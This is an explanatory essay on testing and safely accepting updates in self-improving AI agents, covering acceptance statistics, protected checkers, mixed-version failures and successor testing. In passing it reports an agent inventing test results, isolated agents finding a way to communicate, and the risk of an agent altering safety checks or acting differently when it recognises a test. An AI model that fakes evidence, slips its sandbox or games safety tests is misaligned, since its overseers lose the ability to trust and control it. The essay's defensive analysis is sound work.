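The formula gives a number of comparisons that is always sufficient, but a sharper test can need far fewer. Suppose 2% of tasks are solved only by the new version and 1% only by the old one. A test that counts just these disagreements needs roughly 6,500 comparisons to detect the same one-point gain. Wu and colleagues used a test of this kind on an image classifier, with 25,000 comparisons per attempt. They installed the first candidate, which was right on 3,941 images that the old version got wrong and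 wrong on 954 that the old version got right. The second candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development, but they rejected it after it won 401 comparisons and lost 405 on freshly drawn images.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) try to reduce testing by predicting from the text of an edit whether it is worth running. With GPT-4o, the resulting agents solved 87.0% of held-out tasks, compared with 85.1% for an earlier selection method. Even with 12 runs of each method and 100 held-out tasks, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.9 to 4.7 points, which includes zero. Many published comparisons of self-improving agents are much smaller than this one.

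### Does the stricter rule help?

Wu and colleagues tested several acceptance rules on a small problem for which they knew every right answer. A program estimates the area under each of 36 curves by dividing it into strips, and an update changes the number of strips. They ran 2,000 simulations of 40 rounds each. One rule installed any candidate that looked better on a screening test of eight tasks. When answers had to be within 0.001 of the true area, in 76.5% of the runs this rule installed at least one update that didn't improve the program, and all of those runs included an update that made it worse. When answers had to be within 0.0001, the rule installed only updates that improved the program.

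The error budget prevented all of these mistakes in the first setting and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it used nearly nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate for each update did equally well with slightly fewer comparisons than the budget. In other simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with a mistaken acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the mistaken acceptances it prevented were of updates that had no effect on the score, and it rejected more of the useful updates. An owner might still accept that trade, since an update that doesn't change the score can change something the score doesn't cover.

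The budget also depends on fresh tasks, but many systems reuse one set of validation data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, show what can go wrong when an agent may also make its model more complex. In their example, a model fits a polynomial curve to data and may raise the curve's degree whenever this improves its results. With enough terms, a polynomial can fit any finite set of data perfectly and still predict new data badly. They propose accepting an update only if the validation score improves by a set margin and the model's complexity stays below a limit that depends on the amount of data.

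### Keeping the checker out of reach

The error budget's guarantee fails if an update can change the test. Wu and colleagues therefore put the test program, the fresh data and the record of the budget in a protected layer that no candidate may change. If the owner wants to change this layer, somebody has to justify the change separately, because the old rule cannot approve it. The missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine show that the layer must also include whatever records the evidence.

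This boundary is hard to draw in a large self-updating system. The system may maintain the compiler that builds the test program, the servers that run it and the accounts that control access to it. An update to any of these could change the test's result without changing the test itself. A sandbox is supposed to prevent this, but isolation can fail. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate.

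A protected checker also needs the right tests, and no program can always supply them. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a small example with two functions that each take a number written in binary. Function A returns 1 if exactly one of the last two digits is 1, and function B returns the third digit from the right.

| Input | Last three digits | A | B |
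|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

The functions agree on 3, 5 and 6 but differ on 1. If the owner knows that each function only adds some of these three digits and returns the remainder after dividing by 2, then testing 1, 2 and 4 shows whether the functions agree on every input. Lu proves that no general method can produce such a conclusive set of tests for arbitrary programs, even when there are only two programs to tell apart. People can still find one for programs whose structure they understand. When a system rewrites that structure, they have to check that the old set is still conclusive.

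### Parts that pass separately and fail together

Large systems consist of many services that call one another. Suppose a request passes through three services before it reaches a database, and a new version of each service tries a failed call up to three times instead of once. Tested alone, each new version at most triples the number of requests sent to the database when calls to it fail, which the database can perhaps handle. With all three new versions installed, one original request can lead to 27 requests to the database.

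Mixtures of old and new versions add to the problem, as they did at Knight Capital. If 30 services are being updated at once and each call may reach the old or the new version of a service, there are 2³⁰ possible combinations, about 1.07 billion. Testing each for one second would take 34 years. Testing every pair of versions is quick but can miss faults such as the 27-fold increase, which occurs only when three new versions run together.

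Engineers can avoid most combinations of old and new versions by updating one service at a time in a fixed order. With 30 services, they then need to test only 31 stages, from none updated to all 30, plus the mix of versions within each service while its machines are being updated. This becomes harder as updates become more frequent. If each service is updated once a month and each release takes a day, on average one of the 30 is changing at any moment. If automated developers update every service daily, all 30 are always changing.

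When several edits to one program are combined, it helps to test the combined version again. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent tries several edits in parallel and discards those that fail a check. It then combines what it has learned from the rest into one new version, which must pass a second check before it replaces the old one. The loop uses no benchmark tasks, so its results depend entirely on the quality of these checks.

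### Replacing a program while it runs

Many services can't stop for an update, so the new version has to take over data that the old one has in memory. Engineers call this dynamic software updating. An equivalence proof usually assumes that each version starts fresh, so it doesn't cover a run that begins in the old version and ends in the new one.

Suppose a service keeps a list of blocked account numbers. The old version adds each number to the end and searches the list from start to finish. The new version keeps the list sorted and uses binary search. If both start with an empty list, they always give the same answers. But if the new version inherits the list 40, 10, 30 from the old one, it can give a wrong answer. A search for 40 checks the middle entry, 10, moves right, finds only 30 and reports that account 40 is not blocked.

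The update therefore needs a conversion function T, which in this case sorts the list. The proof must show that for every state s in which the update can happen, the new version starting from T(s) gives the same answers as the old version would have given continuing from s. The update must also wait until no old function is halfway through changing the list. Rolling back needs a conversion in the other direction, which may not exist. For example, if the new version no longer stores the date each account was blocked, the old version can't get those dates back.

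An AI agent's state is harder to convert because much of it is ordinary text, such as notes and unfinished conversations. The agents in *Hyperagents* developed a memory that stored explanations of why earlier versions had done well or badly. A new version may interpret such notes differently, and the notes may also be wrong. If the Darwin Gödel Machine's invented test results had been saved in such a memory, they could have misled a later version that never invented any. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools in the middle of a task, so a single task can involve several versions.

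### Testing a successor's successors

Unlike ordinary software, a self-updating system has to produce its own next version. Version N+1 therefore has to be good at producing version N+2, which has to be good at producing N+3, and so on. Testing this directly would mean building all the later versions before approving N+1.

Version N can judge version N+1 without following the series of versions to its end, because programming skill carries over from one task to another. It can test N+1 on other programming problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on this because editing its own code is a programming task like those in its benchmarks. There is some evidence that this works, since progress soon slowed when Zhang and colleagues had the original version make every edit instead of letting improved versions take over.

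*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose developers found that a version's benchmark score is an imperfect guide to its potential for further improvement. So they judge a version by how well its descendants do.

*Hyperagents* includes a more direct test. Agents that had developed on two tasks, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, each had 50 attempts to improve a program for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad-level maths problems. Agents from a customised Darwin Gödel Machine typically achieved no gain, while hyperagents raised the score from 0 to 0.63. Transferring only the part of the hyperagent that makes edits produced a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for transferring only the part that does the task. Some of the gain was probably easy to achieve, because a program that returns its answers in the wrong format scores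 zero.

Such tests quickly become expensive. If measuring one version's skill takes 50 new versions, measuring the skill of all 50 takes 2,500, and the next generation takes 125,000. Srikanth and colleagues tested one step by having one of AIDE²'s improved agents do the rewriting. It kept producing versions that passed, but the results were too noisy to show whether it did this better than the company's own agent, and more runs were too expensive.

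An owner can use checkable tasks to test whether a new version leaves safety checks alone, as well as how skilled it is. For example, the owner could have version N+1 edit a thousand programs, each containing a safety check it is told not to change, and count how many checks are intact afterwards. If all thousand were intact and the trials were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That bound applies to N+1's work on its own successor only if N+1 treats its own safety checks as it treats those in the test programs, and doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.
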